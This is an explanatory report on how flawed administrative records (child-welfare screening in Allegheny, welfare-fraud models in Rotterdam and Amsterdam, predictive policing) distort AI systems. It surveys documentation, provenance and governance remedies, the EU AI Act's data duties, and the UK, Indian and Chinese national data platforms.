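Pittsburgh lawyer Robin Frank complained to the US Justice Department that the tool discriminates against people with disabilities, and filed or helped with similar complaints for two other families, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that the county said it had not heard from the department. The ACLU says it asked the county twice to comment on the audit and had received no comment by publication.

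### A year and a half of wrong scores

For about the first year and a half, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, traced most of the problem to database queries that wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. The fault was in the data the model received in use, which was worse than the data it was trained on, as happened when the Boston hospital changed its codes.

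The error created an accidental experiment. The researchers recalculated what the score should have been for each of 11,802 reports and checked whether staff had followed the score shown on screen.

When the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that should have had a higher score and around 30 percent of the others. They seem to have noticed that something was missing. Investigators, who did not see the scores, later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores should have been higher, and for 15 percent of the other families they visited.

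Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66 percent of all reports with that mark. The recalculated scores also reflect some information that changed after the call, which could make staff look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the zeros.

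Staff could catch these errors because they had heard the call and could open the original records. They had also done the job for years without a score. Screeners hired today lack that experience and might be less ready to distrust the score.

### Do staff narrow the racial gap or widen it?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what staff did with what the tool would have done alone. They assumed that the tool would refer every report with a score of 15 or more for investigation.

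| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Staff cut the tool's gap by more than half. The cutoff of 15 produces one of the largest gaps, but staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cutoff the researchers tried. In interviews, staff said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses.

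The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the first two rows matter more for judging its actual effect. In those rows, the racial gap shrank a little while the share of children investigated rose in both groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who excluded different reports, found that the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent and the racial gap did not change significantly.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the longest comparison with human decisions. The three researchers, two of whom helped develop the tool, used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. They calculated the scores that the latest version of the tool would have given most of the older reports.

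Before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The gap was 6.4 points even when the score and the allegations were similar, so the human system was already treating similar reports differently. After the tool was introduced, the overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points. It later widened somewhat, but the improvement lasted among reports with scores of 18 or more, where the tool closed 65 percent of the gap.

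The default to investigate probably explains much of this. Staff can ignore a score alone, but the high-risk protocol recommends an investigation and requires a supervisor to approve any exception. If so, part of the benefit comes from the rule for using the scores, and the same model might have had a smaller effect without it.

Something else that changed in 2016 might have narrowed the gap. For investigations, the researchers could only check that the trends for Black and white children had been similar beforehand. For removals, they had a better test because they could compare against reports that the law requires the county to investigate, which the tool can't influence. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 points, or about half, though the estimate is fairly uncertain.

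Allegheny County DHS uses this research in its reply to critics. Its 2024 summary cites an earlier version of the study, which put the improvement among the highest scores at 83 percent, compared with 65 percent in the published version. It also cites a county-commissioned evaluation. The summary of that evaluation, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), attributes the smaller gaps to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes", so it doesn't isolate the model's effect.

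### Checking the tool against something other than removals

The smaller gap does not appear to result from staff overlooking more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the reports that staff dismissed but that involved a child who entered foster care within six months. The rate of such mistakes fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became 18 percent less common in both groups.

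These measures rely on the decisions of the same child welfare system. A study in Michigan, which Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, found that reports about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny has a similar disparity, the removal label contains that bias, and so does any test that treats removals as the correct outcome. The same problem affects the county's claim that screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismiss a quarter of the highest-risk ones, because the tool's own scores determine which reports are in those groups.

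Hospital records are a better test than removals of whether such tools protect children, because child welfare staff don't create those records. In Larimer County, Colorado, researchers randomly decided when staff could see the score of a similar tool. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), the report on the Larimer experiment, also found a smaller racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. In Allegheny, the improvement was mostly among high-risk children. Only 4 percent of the children in the Larimer cases were Black, while over half of Allegheny's reports involve a Black child.

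Staff don't always pay much attention to scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and noticed very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the model relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. Judging a tool by its scores alone may therefore overstate both the harm done by a biased tool and the good done by an accurate one.

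### Who had a say

The county held six public meetings about the project, where presenters said the tool would use only data the county already collected. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) notes that the county's process evaluation named the agency's own staff and, as outside parties, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Parents who had been through an investigation are not on that list. The presenters' statement also leaves open whether a treatment record from ten years ago should count against someone.

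In a separate study, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others discussed such tools, and most of their comments were negative. Allegheny County DHS replied that many of their concerns did not seem justified and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. The point about evidence is reasonable for participants who thought the tool made racial gaps worse. But others wanted the county to give the money to families instead, and evidence about gaps in investigations doesn't address that request.

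The county's web page still describes the tool as in use in 2026, and its third version is the latest. The county has also worked with researchers, including Baumann, on a model that helps direct rental assistance to tenants. The records behind such a model may have some of the same gaps, but a family it wrongly flags is offered help rather than visited by an investigator.

### How Rotterdam's checks became labels

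Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks with investigations that followed a tip. A model trained on such a mixture can learn false patterns even if every investigator reaches the right conclusion.

Suppose 20 percent of young recipients and 20 percent of older ones break a rule. The city checks 100 older people at random and finds 20 violations. It also checks 100 young people, each after someone reported them, and finds 50. Every label is correct, but a model trained on these 200 cases will rate young people as two and a half times as risky. Unless the developers know why each check began, they can't tell that the reports caused the difference. They could avoid the problem by training only on random checks, but they would have far fewer cases.

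When WIRED and Lighthouse Reports ran the model, they found that being young, being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise a person's score. The city's choice of whom to investigate may explain this, but the reporters could not test that without the labels. Parents may also have more changes in their circumstances to report, and therefore more chances to forget one, and some groups may break the rules more often.

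Other faults, such as the language variables and the comments reduced to ones and zeros, clearly came from the developers, and better records would not have fixed them.

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The model had prompted at most a third of each year's investigations.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients and tested the model for bias before using it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025.

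The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers responded by *reweighting* the training data, which means counting some past cases more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 migrants, 50 of them labelled "investigation worthy", and 100 other people, 25 of them with that label. The overall rate is 37.5 percent. Giving each labelled migrant a weight of 0.75 and each unlabelled one a weight of 1.25 lowers the migrants' rate from 50 to 37.5 percent. Similar weights raise the other group's rate from 25 to 37.5 percent. Features that stand in for migrant background then become less useful for predicting the label.

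In tests on past cases, this largely removed the gap. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

The weights corrected for a pattern in old investigations that new applicants may not have followed. The correction would have made the model fairer if caseworkers had been unfairly suspicious of migrants, but it would have gone too far if the old data contained unusually many migrants with real problems for some other reason. It is impossible to tell from the labels which was the case. The pilot was also short, so chance may have affected the results.

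Amsterdam's caseworkers went back to choosing applications without the model. Their choices had produced the training labels, so the city still faces the question of whether those choices are fair.

### Predictive policing and unlawful police work

Police departments have generally shared less about their models than Allegheny or Amsterdam. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) therefore looked instead for places where courts or government investigators had dealt with corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing, and where the police had also used or developed predictive systems. It found thirteen. The paper uses "dirty data" to include both records of unlawful stops and arrests and crime figures that officers had falsified.

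The evidence is much stronger for some of these places than for others. Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an attacker, using arrest records from a department that federal investigators had found to be violating people's rights. In New Orleans, the review found extensive evidence of unlawful policing and a very high risk that the resulting records had reached a predictive system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the police had disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether such records had been used this way.

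An overlap of this kind proves that a department had bad records available when it used a predictive system, but not that the system used those records or that they changed its predictions. A model trained on burglaries that residents reported might contain few traces of illegal drug stops, but it would be badly affected if officers had falsified the burglary reports to make crime look lower. To test whether bad records changed the predictions, an auditor would need to know which files and years the department used, and then retrain the model without the suspect records and compare the results. The simulations of Oakland and Bogotá show how faulty records can distort such a model, but they didn't use any of these departments' own systems.

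The review shifts the burden of proof to police departments. A department that knows its officers made unlawful arrests in certain years should be able to say whether its model was trained on records of those arrests. In most of the thirteen places reviewed, the public could not find out.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, evaluated an early version of the Chicago list with 426 people on it. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who were not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for one, perhaps because detectives used the list to look for suspects. If so, accurate arrest records would not have solved the problem. The police said that later versions were better, and the city ended the programme in 2019.

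## Documentation, provenance and governance in the data commons literature

Someone at an agency usually knows why an investigation began or when a rule changed, but a developer who receives only the finished table does not. Much of the advice on sharing this knowledge comes from writers on *data commons*, who use the term in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of data commons

The oldest meaning goes back to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that users help write, monitoring, and a cheap way to settle disputes. Data don't run out as fish do, but people may stop supplying data, or supply false data, if they distrust whoever holds it.

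The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, applies this idea to AI and defines data commons as collaboratively governed systems for sharing data. Its *Launch* (2025) introduces a four-stage guide. Organisers identify the data that developers need and the data that already exists, then agree on rules with the people affected and put them in a formal agreement. Next, they build the commons, evaluate it and make changes.

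The computer scientist Robert Grossman describes a data commons as a technical platform that keeps data and computing power together, so that researchers can analyse the data there instead of downloading it. He recommends giving datasets permanent identifiers, lasting descriptions and standard ways for software to request them. One such platform, the US National Cancer Institute's Genomic Data Commons, reprocesses raw files from different cancer studies with the same software, so that differences between laboratories' methods aren't mistaken for differences between tumours.

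Google's Data Commons is a large graph of public statistics that connects figures from many agencies through shared identifiers for places and variables. A user can look up a county's unemployment rate without knowing which agency publishes it. The graph also links figures to their sources, which matters because two agencies may define unemployment differently.

Administrative records need both proper description and governance that includes the people in them. Following all of Grossman's advice doesn't guarantee those people a say, and a community can write excellent rules for data that nobody has described properly.

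### What a datasheet asks

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for datasets. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, collection, cleaning, uses and maintenance, and are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. They dropped a separate section on law and ethics because product teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together.

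One question is whether the dataset contains every possible case or only a sample, and whether the sample is representative. From an honest answer for Rotterdam, developers would have learned that the city had chosen many of its cases because of tips. Another question is whether anyone verified what people reported, and answering it could expose misreporting.

The questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" don't directly cover who gains if a value is high or low, or whether a definition changed while the agency was collecting the data. Gebru and colleagues expected users to adapt the list to their own field, and for administrative data it needs at least these two additions.

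In its AI guidance, the UK Government partly fills this gap by telling departments to document why they collected the data, which policy decisions and rules the data reflect, and what assumptions shaped any later changes. If a benefits office records a given year's rule on gifts, a developer can see what "violation" meant that year.

### The statisticians' toolkit

After police-recorded crime statistics lost their accreditation in 2014, the UK Statistics Authority published a toolkit for the quality assurance of administrative data. Under the toolkit, statisticians should find out how and why an agency collects its data, stay in regular contact with the agency, learn what checks it makes, and carry out their own. They should also consider whether performance targets could distort the figures.

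The amount of checking depends on the risk of error and on how much the public relies on the result. Basic assurance may be enough for a minor statistic from a reliable source, while a politically important statistic from a doubtful source needs a thorough investigation. By that standard, data for a model used to send investigators to people's homes would need very thorough checks.

The toolkit is for published statistics, though, and a total can be accurate because large errors offset each other, as in the 2020 US census. A developer therefore also needs to know how many people are missing from each group and how often each group's recorded outcomes are wrong. The UK Government recommends notes on known biases and how well a dataset represents the population. It cites health research datasets whose notes mention limitations in models that analyse skin.

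The same guidance says that datasets need not be complete, as long as the data they contain are accurate. That is reasonable when the missing people resemble those in the dataset, but Meng's formula shows how poor the advice is when they don't.

### Descriptions that software can read

Software can't easily check a datasheet written in ordinary prose. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, puts part of a dataset's description into a structured file. It builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines, as Oderinwale and Longpre (2024) point out in their advice to the US Commerce Department, *Future and AI-Ready Data Strategies*.

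A Croissant file can list a dataset's files, the columns in each table and the type of value each column should contain. If an agency replaces a column of dates with free text, a program can detect the mismatch before training starts. The program won't detect that the agency stopped counting gifts as violations, because the "violation" column still contains only ones and zeros.

### Provenance and versions

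*Provenance* is the record of a dataset's origin and every change made to it since. The Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) extends the definition to include who has owned, accessed and used the data. The foundation, an American nonprofit, wants the US government to require such records for federal AI systems, purchases and research funding.

Provenance records can show where a value came from, but not whether it's true. Suppose an agency exports its investigation files on 1 March and runs a program that turns caseworkers' comments into ones and zeros. A provenance record would identify the export, the version of the program, the person who ran it and the resulting table. If someone later discovers that the program counted blank spaces as comments, the agency can find every table it affected and every team that received one. But if an investigator made up a violation, the agency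 can trace it only to the false entry.

Keeping track of dataset versions matters even when nobody makes a mistake. In the Dutch birth contest, later revisions to a household file could reveal which couples went on to have a child. Oderinwale and Longpre recommend saving each version and recording when someone created, edited or deleted data. A developer could then train on the file as it stood on the day of the prediction. The UK Government's checklist likewise includes whether a team could reconstruct its training dataset exactly.

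Copies of datasets on other websites can become outdated. Oderinwale and Longpre found that one US patent dataset on Google's cloud service included only patents granted up to 2014. If a copy is undated, a developer might mistake the lack of later patents for a sudden end to patenting in a field.

An agency should also keep old definitions and code lists, with the dates on which each applied. Without them, nobody can build a reliable crosswalk between two periods, or even tell that one is needed.

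### Raw data beside cleaned data

An invented example illustrates the UK guidance's warning against training on aggregated "gold" tables. Two districts each have 1,000 benefit recipients, and in each district 10 percent of them broke a rule. The gold table has one row per district, both showing 10 percent. The detailed records show that 200 people in each district moved house recently and that 30 percent of them broke the rule, compared with 5 percent of the others. A developer who has only the gold table can't discover this pattern.

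The cleaned "silver" layer can also mislead. If officials delete every record marked "childless" in one field but listing two children in another, they may remove many parents who have recently separated. A developer who can compare the silver table with the raw "bronze" one can see which people were removed. Microsoft's *Government Data Commons*, a guide for governments, similarly recommends keeping documents in their original format even when an agency also converts them.

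Keeping raw records creates a privacy risk, since they contain the most personal detail. Gebru and colleagues ask whether an agency promised to delete data after a certain time. If it did, keeping that promise may prevent it from reconstructing an old training table.

### Stewards and corrections

A *data steward* is a named person or office responsible for a dataset. The UK Government wants stewards to handle quality, access and incidents, and to publish a log of changes. Esynergy, a consultancy that contributed to the guidance, warned that "accountability without authority fails". A steward who can't make a local office change its forms, or pay for better ones, can do little more than describe problems with the data.

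Corrections have to get from the person described to the people who use the data. For the Rotterdam man who cleared his name after two appeals, the city would have had to change his recorded outcome, issue a new version of the table and tell everyone who held the old one. Developers who had trained models on the old version would then have had to decide whether to retrain them. A public email address is useful for reporting a mistake, but not for the later steps.

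The people described in the data may also notice problems that staff have overlooked. Welfare recipients can explain why so many of them miss a reporting deadline, which might persuade a city not to label every late form as fraud. In The GovLab's *Why Responsible Data Access will determine the Future of AI* (2025), participation is also a way to establish a "social license", or broad public acceptance, for reusing data for a new purpose.

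### A record for a table of fraud investigations

The table below is a completed record for an invented city with 40,000 welfare recipients. The data consist of 10,000 investigations from 2019 to 2024.

| Entry | What the city wrote | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To recover overpaid benefits | Nobody designed the data to measure fraud |
| People included | 2,000 random checks, 5,000 after tips and 3,000 themed checks; violation rates were 20, 50 and 40 percent | Coverage gap: most cases are not typical of recipients |
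| Label | "Violation" includes late forms and does not record intent | The model would predict rule-breaking, not fraud |
| Who gains from the value | From 2021 to 2023, teams had a target of finding violations in 45 percent of checks. Reviewers found no evidence for 30 of 250 violations from those years, compared with 5 of 250 from other years | Misreporting: some violations are probably false |
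| History of the definition | Since January 2022, gifts under €1,000 a year no longer count. They made up 15 percent of earlier violations | Category change: old and new labels differ |
| Errors by group | A second team rechecked 500 random cases in each of two districts and found 125 violations in both. The first team had recorded 110 in North and 90 in South | Label bias: South would look safer than it is |
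| Processing | Language code 0 means "not asked" in some offices and "Dutch" in others | One value has two meanings |
| Version and corrections | Copied on 1 March 2025, when 300 violations were under appeal. A fifth of appeals succeed | About 60 labels will probably change |

Without this record, a developer would see 10,000 rows with an overall violation rate of 41 percent. A developer who has the record might test the model only on random checks, since the others came from selected groups. Only in 2024 did neither the target nor the old definition apply. If the city spread its random checks evenly over the six years, about 333 of them took place in 2024, enough to estimate the city's violation rate to within about 4 percentage points.

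If the raw files show which violations involved small gifts, the developer can relabel them and also use the random checks from 2019 and 2020. That brings the number to about 1,000 and narrows the margin to about 2.5 points. The developer would still have to allow for violations that investigators missed, especially in South. The city might reasonably conclude its table is too weak to support a model.

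A standard datasheet would have prompted most of these entries, but probably not the one on targets, which the statisticians' toolkit covers. The recheck in North and South is the most expensive entry because the city has to investigate people a second time.

### Data duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union is turning some of this advice into law. Article 10 of its AI Act covers the data used to build *high-risk* systems, which include many that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits and several used in policing. Developers must document where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how they prepared the data, and what they assume it measures. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce those biases.

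The datasets have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also suit the place where the system will operate and the people there. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check for bias, which European privacy law would otherwise make difficult.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing.

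The duties fall on whoever develops the system, but an outside company can't document a target or a rule change that the agency never mentioned. Ceccon and colleagues note that the law does not specify how developers should look for bias. It is also unclear whether data on past investigations could ever be "sufficiently representative" of everyone on welfare.

### Measuring bias in a dataset

Ceccon and colleagues proposed *data bias profiles* in 2025 as a step towards such a method. A profile summarises a dataset in three numbers, each comparing a historically advantaged group with a disadvantaged one.

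The first number measures representation:

representation difference = advantaged group's share − disadvantaged group's share

If 89 percent of the people in a dataset are white, the difference is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78.

Another number measures how well the other features act as proxies for a protected characteristic, such as gender. The developer trains a second model to guess the characteristic from those features. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a well-known dataset for predicting income, the score for gender was 0.93, so deleting the gender column would do little to hide a person's gender.

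The remaining number, *separation difference*, is meant to detect label bias. It uses the chance that a model ranks a person with the outcome above a person without it. Suppose this chance is 85 percent when both people are men and 75 percent when both are women, a gap of 0.10. Suppose it is 90 percent when a man has the outcome and a woman does not, but 70 percent when a woman has it and a man does not, a gap of 0.20. The separation difference is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. If officials often miss the outcome among women, women's labels become harder to predict, and the separation difference should rise.

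Label bias deserves the closest attention of the three. In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners made the model about as unfair as removing every woman from the training data.

The profiles also helped predict which remedy would work. They showed strong proxies for marital status in the income data and weak ones for race in an employment dataset. As expected, deleting the strongest proxy made the income model much fairer but hardly changed the employment model.

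Ceccon and colleagues offer no threshold for an acceptable score. They also concede that it may be impossible to distinguish a faulty record from a real difference between groups, since women's incomes, for example, could be harder to predict. In data on reoffending, the separation difference barely rose even when the researchers deliberately falsified labels. A profile is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but the city in the example would still need its second team of investigators.

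In *Smart Data Portfolios*, Yalta and Yalta (2026) propose an approach modelled on financial regulation. A regulator would decide which categories of data a developer may use, limit each category's share of the training data, and cap the overall risk. It could, for instance, allow no more than a fifth of the cases to come from tips. This would make developers' choices easier to compare, but someone must first quantify each category's risk, which requires the kind of information that good documentation contains.

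### Open release or controlled access

A Microsoft guide advises governments to put public records online as soon as possible, in their existing format and with an open licence, and to improve the descriptions later. It argues that start-ups and researchers everywhere should have equal access to data. Microsoft develops AI and sells some of the tools the guide recommends, so it has an interest in this policy. Early release still makes sense for old reports and recordings of public meetings, which might otherwise stay in storage for years while an agency describes them.

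Publishing a table of fraud investigations before documenting it would be a mistake, even if the table contained no names. Developers could copy it before the city added the note on targets, and their copies would never contain the warning. Microsoft itself says provenance and possible bias matter most in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, and suggests tags that show whether anyone has checked a dataset for bias.

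Controlled access keeps sensitive records safer but means fewer outsiders can find mistakes. The UK Government describes a platform at the environment department that restricts access to particular tables and columns and logs what users do. An agency can also keep the records closed and publish the documentation, which in the case of the invented city identifies nobody. It might be reluctant to do so, because Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can create legal risks for the organisation behind it, and few city governments would want to publish the entry on targets.

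### One curator or many

A central team can apply the same definitions everywhere and compare offices side by side. According to the UK guidance, the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, says a single reliable source speeds up later AI projects. But central copies can go out of date. The Department for Education has built a store of official content for AI companies, and its software has to detect every policy change or the store will supply old rules.

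In *federated learning*, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them and returns an improved model, and the process repeats. The National Health Service favours this method for research because patient records stay in place.

The drawback of federated learning is that nobody sees all the rows together. If code 0 means "not asked" at one hospital and "English" at another, the combined model will mix the two meanings, and the coordinator may never find out. Each site therefore needs especially good documentation. It makes sense for local staff to write it, because they know how people actually fill in the forms, while the central team can decide what every site must document.

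### Consent or public mandate

The GovLab wants the people affected to help set the rules. Governments often rely instead on what British law calls a *public task*, which lets an authority use personal data when its official duties require it, without asking each person. The UK guidance mentions this legal basis but also reports that health service leaders stress clear consent and respect for patients who opt out.

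Individual consent can make coverage worse. If a tenth of patients opted out and were about one and a half times as likely as the others to have an illness, the remaining records would understate how common it is by about 5 percent. Consent also means little when people must supply the data to receive benefits.

These objections are much weaker against collective participation. A panel of welfare recipients could reject a label or forbid a particular use without removing anyone's record from the dataset. It is hard to know whether such panels would work for records that people must supply. The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) counted 60 data commons, about a third of which concern culture, language and knowledge preservation. Some of the best-known examples rely on volunteers who record their voices or add roads to a map and who, unlike welfare recipients, can stop contributing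 if they dislike the rules.

### Does documentation change what developers do?

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment that used photos of faces rather than administrative records. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a system that would recognise thieves in a chain of jewellery shops. Most of the people in the 171 training photos were white, and most were men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that acknowledged this imbalance. All the engineers worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud.

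Seven of the eleven engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the twelve without one. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was on many people's minds.

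The recordings show more clearly how a datasheet can help. One engineer joked that much of it was irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it, and began to feel uncomfortable about using their photos. Another wanted to know why the creators had deleted some images. That is also a good question to ask a government agency about its data. Only one participant raised no ethical problem, even when Boyd asked directly, and that engineer had never opened the datasheet.

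The sessions were too short to show whether the engineers who noticed a problem would have built a better system. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), a later pilot study, also left this untested. It tried a new layout for documents that describe AI models, again with 23 people, and measured how quickly they understood a document and which version they preferred, but not what they decided afterwards.

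The Boston hospital study is stronger evidence that knowing what codes mean can improve a model, but its researchers applied that knowledge themselves. Developers with a deadline might not read a code list even if they had one.

Many datasets also lack the documentation developers would need most. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined public collections of machine-learning data and found that creators documented a dataset's uses most fully and its collection and processing least. Coverage gaps and changed definitions usually arise in those two stages. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 studies of how people use them. They found that staff often lack the time and incentives to write good documentation, and that the work fits poorly into their routines.

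Automation could reduce that burden. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* programme uses language models to rewrite unclear definitions and check whether descriptions are complete. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to think about their choices while they can still change them. Language models have improved greatly since that proposal and could now draft much of the invented city's record from its manuals and code, but the draft would omit the 45 percent target if managers had mentioned it only in meetings.

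## How government data platforms follow these practices, and who controls them

The United Kingdom, India and China are building national platforms that supply data for AI. Each follows some of the recommended practices, but they differ in who chooses the data and what developers can learn about its quality.

### The UK's National Data Library

The UK government has run an open data website, data.gov.uk, since 2010. In early 2026 it began turning the site into the National Data Library, according to the Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library*. That agency, part of the technology ministry, runs the site. Most of the library consists of links to files that public bodies keep on their own websites.

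The old site left every publishing decision to those bodies, with poor results. At least a quarter of the links led to error pages, and many datasets came from organisations that no longer existed, according to *What's changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026), a post on the official Data in government blog.

A central team now picks widely used datasets and writes pages explaining what each one covers, who publishes it and how to get it. By October 2026 it had published over 70 of these pages, according to the Government Digital Service's *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026). All other datasets stay in a directory where public bodies still choose what to list. The team has removed more than 60,000 broken links from this directory.

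Most directory entries are descriptions that software collects from other government sites. The Government Digital Service admits that this software has limited how much accurate *metadata* (information about a dataset) it can collect, and is testing a replacement. But the roadmap rules out making public bodies publish data or follow common standards, so the library can't require a benefits office, for example, to start recording why it opens investigations.

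The government has set aside over £100 million for the library and started five pilot projects, according to DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026). One would explore linking records of earnings, benefits and energy use to find households that need help with their bills. Coverage gaps could matter a lot here because a struggling household that has never claimed a benefit will have fewer records to link.

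### India's AIKosh

India's platform, AIKosh, stores datasets and AI models from public bodies, companies and research institutions. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, according to the OECD's *India AI Datasets Platform*.

IndiaAI's *User manual for AIKosh* describes how a dataset gets onto the platform. A contributor uploads a file and fills in a form on its source, licence, period, area and update schedule. An administrator at the contributor's organisation reviews the submission, and then the platform's staff review it. Users can see each column's number of blanks, average, range and spread. They can also load earlier versions of a dataset, which would help a developer reconstruct an old training table.

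The form has a free-text box for how the dataset was made but no separate field for targets or rule changes, so a contributor would have to think of mentioning them. Every dataset also gets an "AI readiness score", meant to help users judge how usable it is for AI.

### China's plan for industry datasets

In June 2026, China's National Data Administration published a plan to build training datasets in 19 sectors, including health care, education and public security. It covers company data as well as government records. Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) compares it unfavourably with the agency's April draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). However, the final plan added social credit, the system that combines information from courts, tax offices, the police and market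 regulators.

*Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reports that a national platform has been on trial since 29 April 2026. The data can stay with the organisations that hold them, while officials manage a central catalogue and monitor the datasets' progress. Suppliers publish and evaluate datasets on the platform, and users search it.

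Under Chinese standards from 2025, evaluators check datasets for accuracy, completeness, timeliness and consistency. Hoffman reports that a high-quality dataset should also be large, secure and widely used, produce good results and have a "correct" viewpoint. It must not contain discriminatory content or violate "socialist core values". An accurate record could therefore fail because officials dislike what it reveals. Scripted news is already common in Chinese training data, and the requirements on viewpoint and values could extend political selection to more specialised material.

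To judge whether a dataset meets the requirement for good results, the draft plan combines checks of the data with feedback from models trained on them. But if the test records have the same gaps as the training records, as in the example of North and South, a faulty dataset will seem to produce an excellent model. The draft also calls for the whole country to accept a single evaluation of each dataset. This would save a lot of repeated work, but one evaluator's mistake would affect users of the dataset nationwide.

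| | UK National Data Library | India's AIKosh | China's national platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Mostly links to open data | Datasets, AI models and tools | A catalogue of datasets held elsewhere |
| Who selects the data | Public bodies, plus a central team for the curated pages | Contributors, with two stages of approval | Suppliers, within a state plan |
| Quality information | Explanations on curated pages, uneven descriptions elsewhere | Readiness score, column statistics and earlier versions | Evaluation against state standards |

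### What happened when AI agents used British data

*UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) describes NDL-Lite, a prototype of the National Data Library that the Open Data Institute released in March 2026. The team copied over 100,000 files (38 gigabytes) from six government sources and put them into a consistent structure. It then let AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, work with the files. One agent combined figures on electric car chargers with transcripts of parliamentary debates and produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging in under a minute.

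The Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* reports that building the prototype took limited resources and relied largely on open-source tools. The data files were a bigger problem. Simperl writes that many datasets on data.gov.uk had vague or misleading titles and little or no metadata. Date formats also varied, so without a note on the format, "03/04/2025" could mean 3 April or 4 March.

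A search for crime statistics mostly found releases from individual local authorities, which the team could not combine into a national picture. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not changed since 2018. A newer version existed, but the prototype could not get it through the Office for National Statistics (ONS) API. Because police recording has improved so much since 2014, an agent that joined the old file to recent figures from elsewhere could mistake better recording for more crime.

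The ONS's own economic data were much easier to use. They also lacked attached metadata, but they had clear titles and a consistent format.

Simperl says the agents turned to less reliable websites because of problems like these. Still, it is reasonable for an agent that finds a crime file from 2018 to look for something newer. The prototype also came out before the government finished repairing the directory in August 2026, so some of these problems may be gone.

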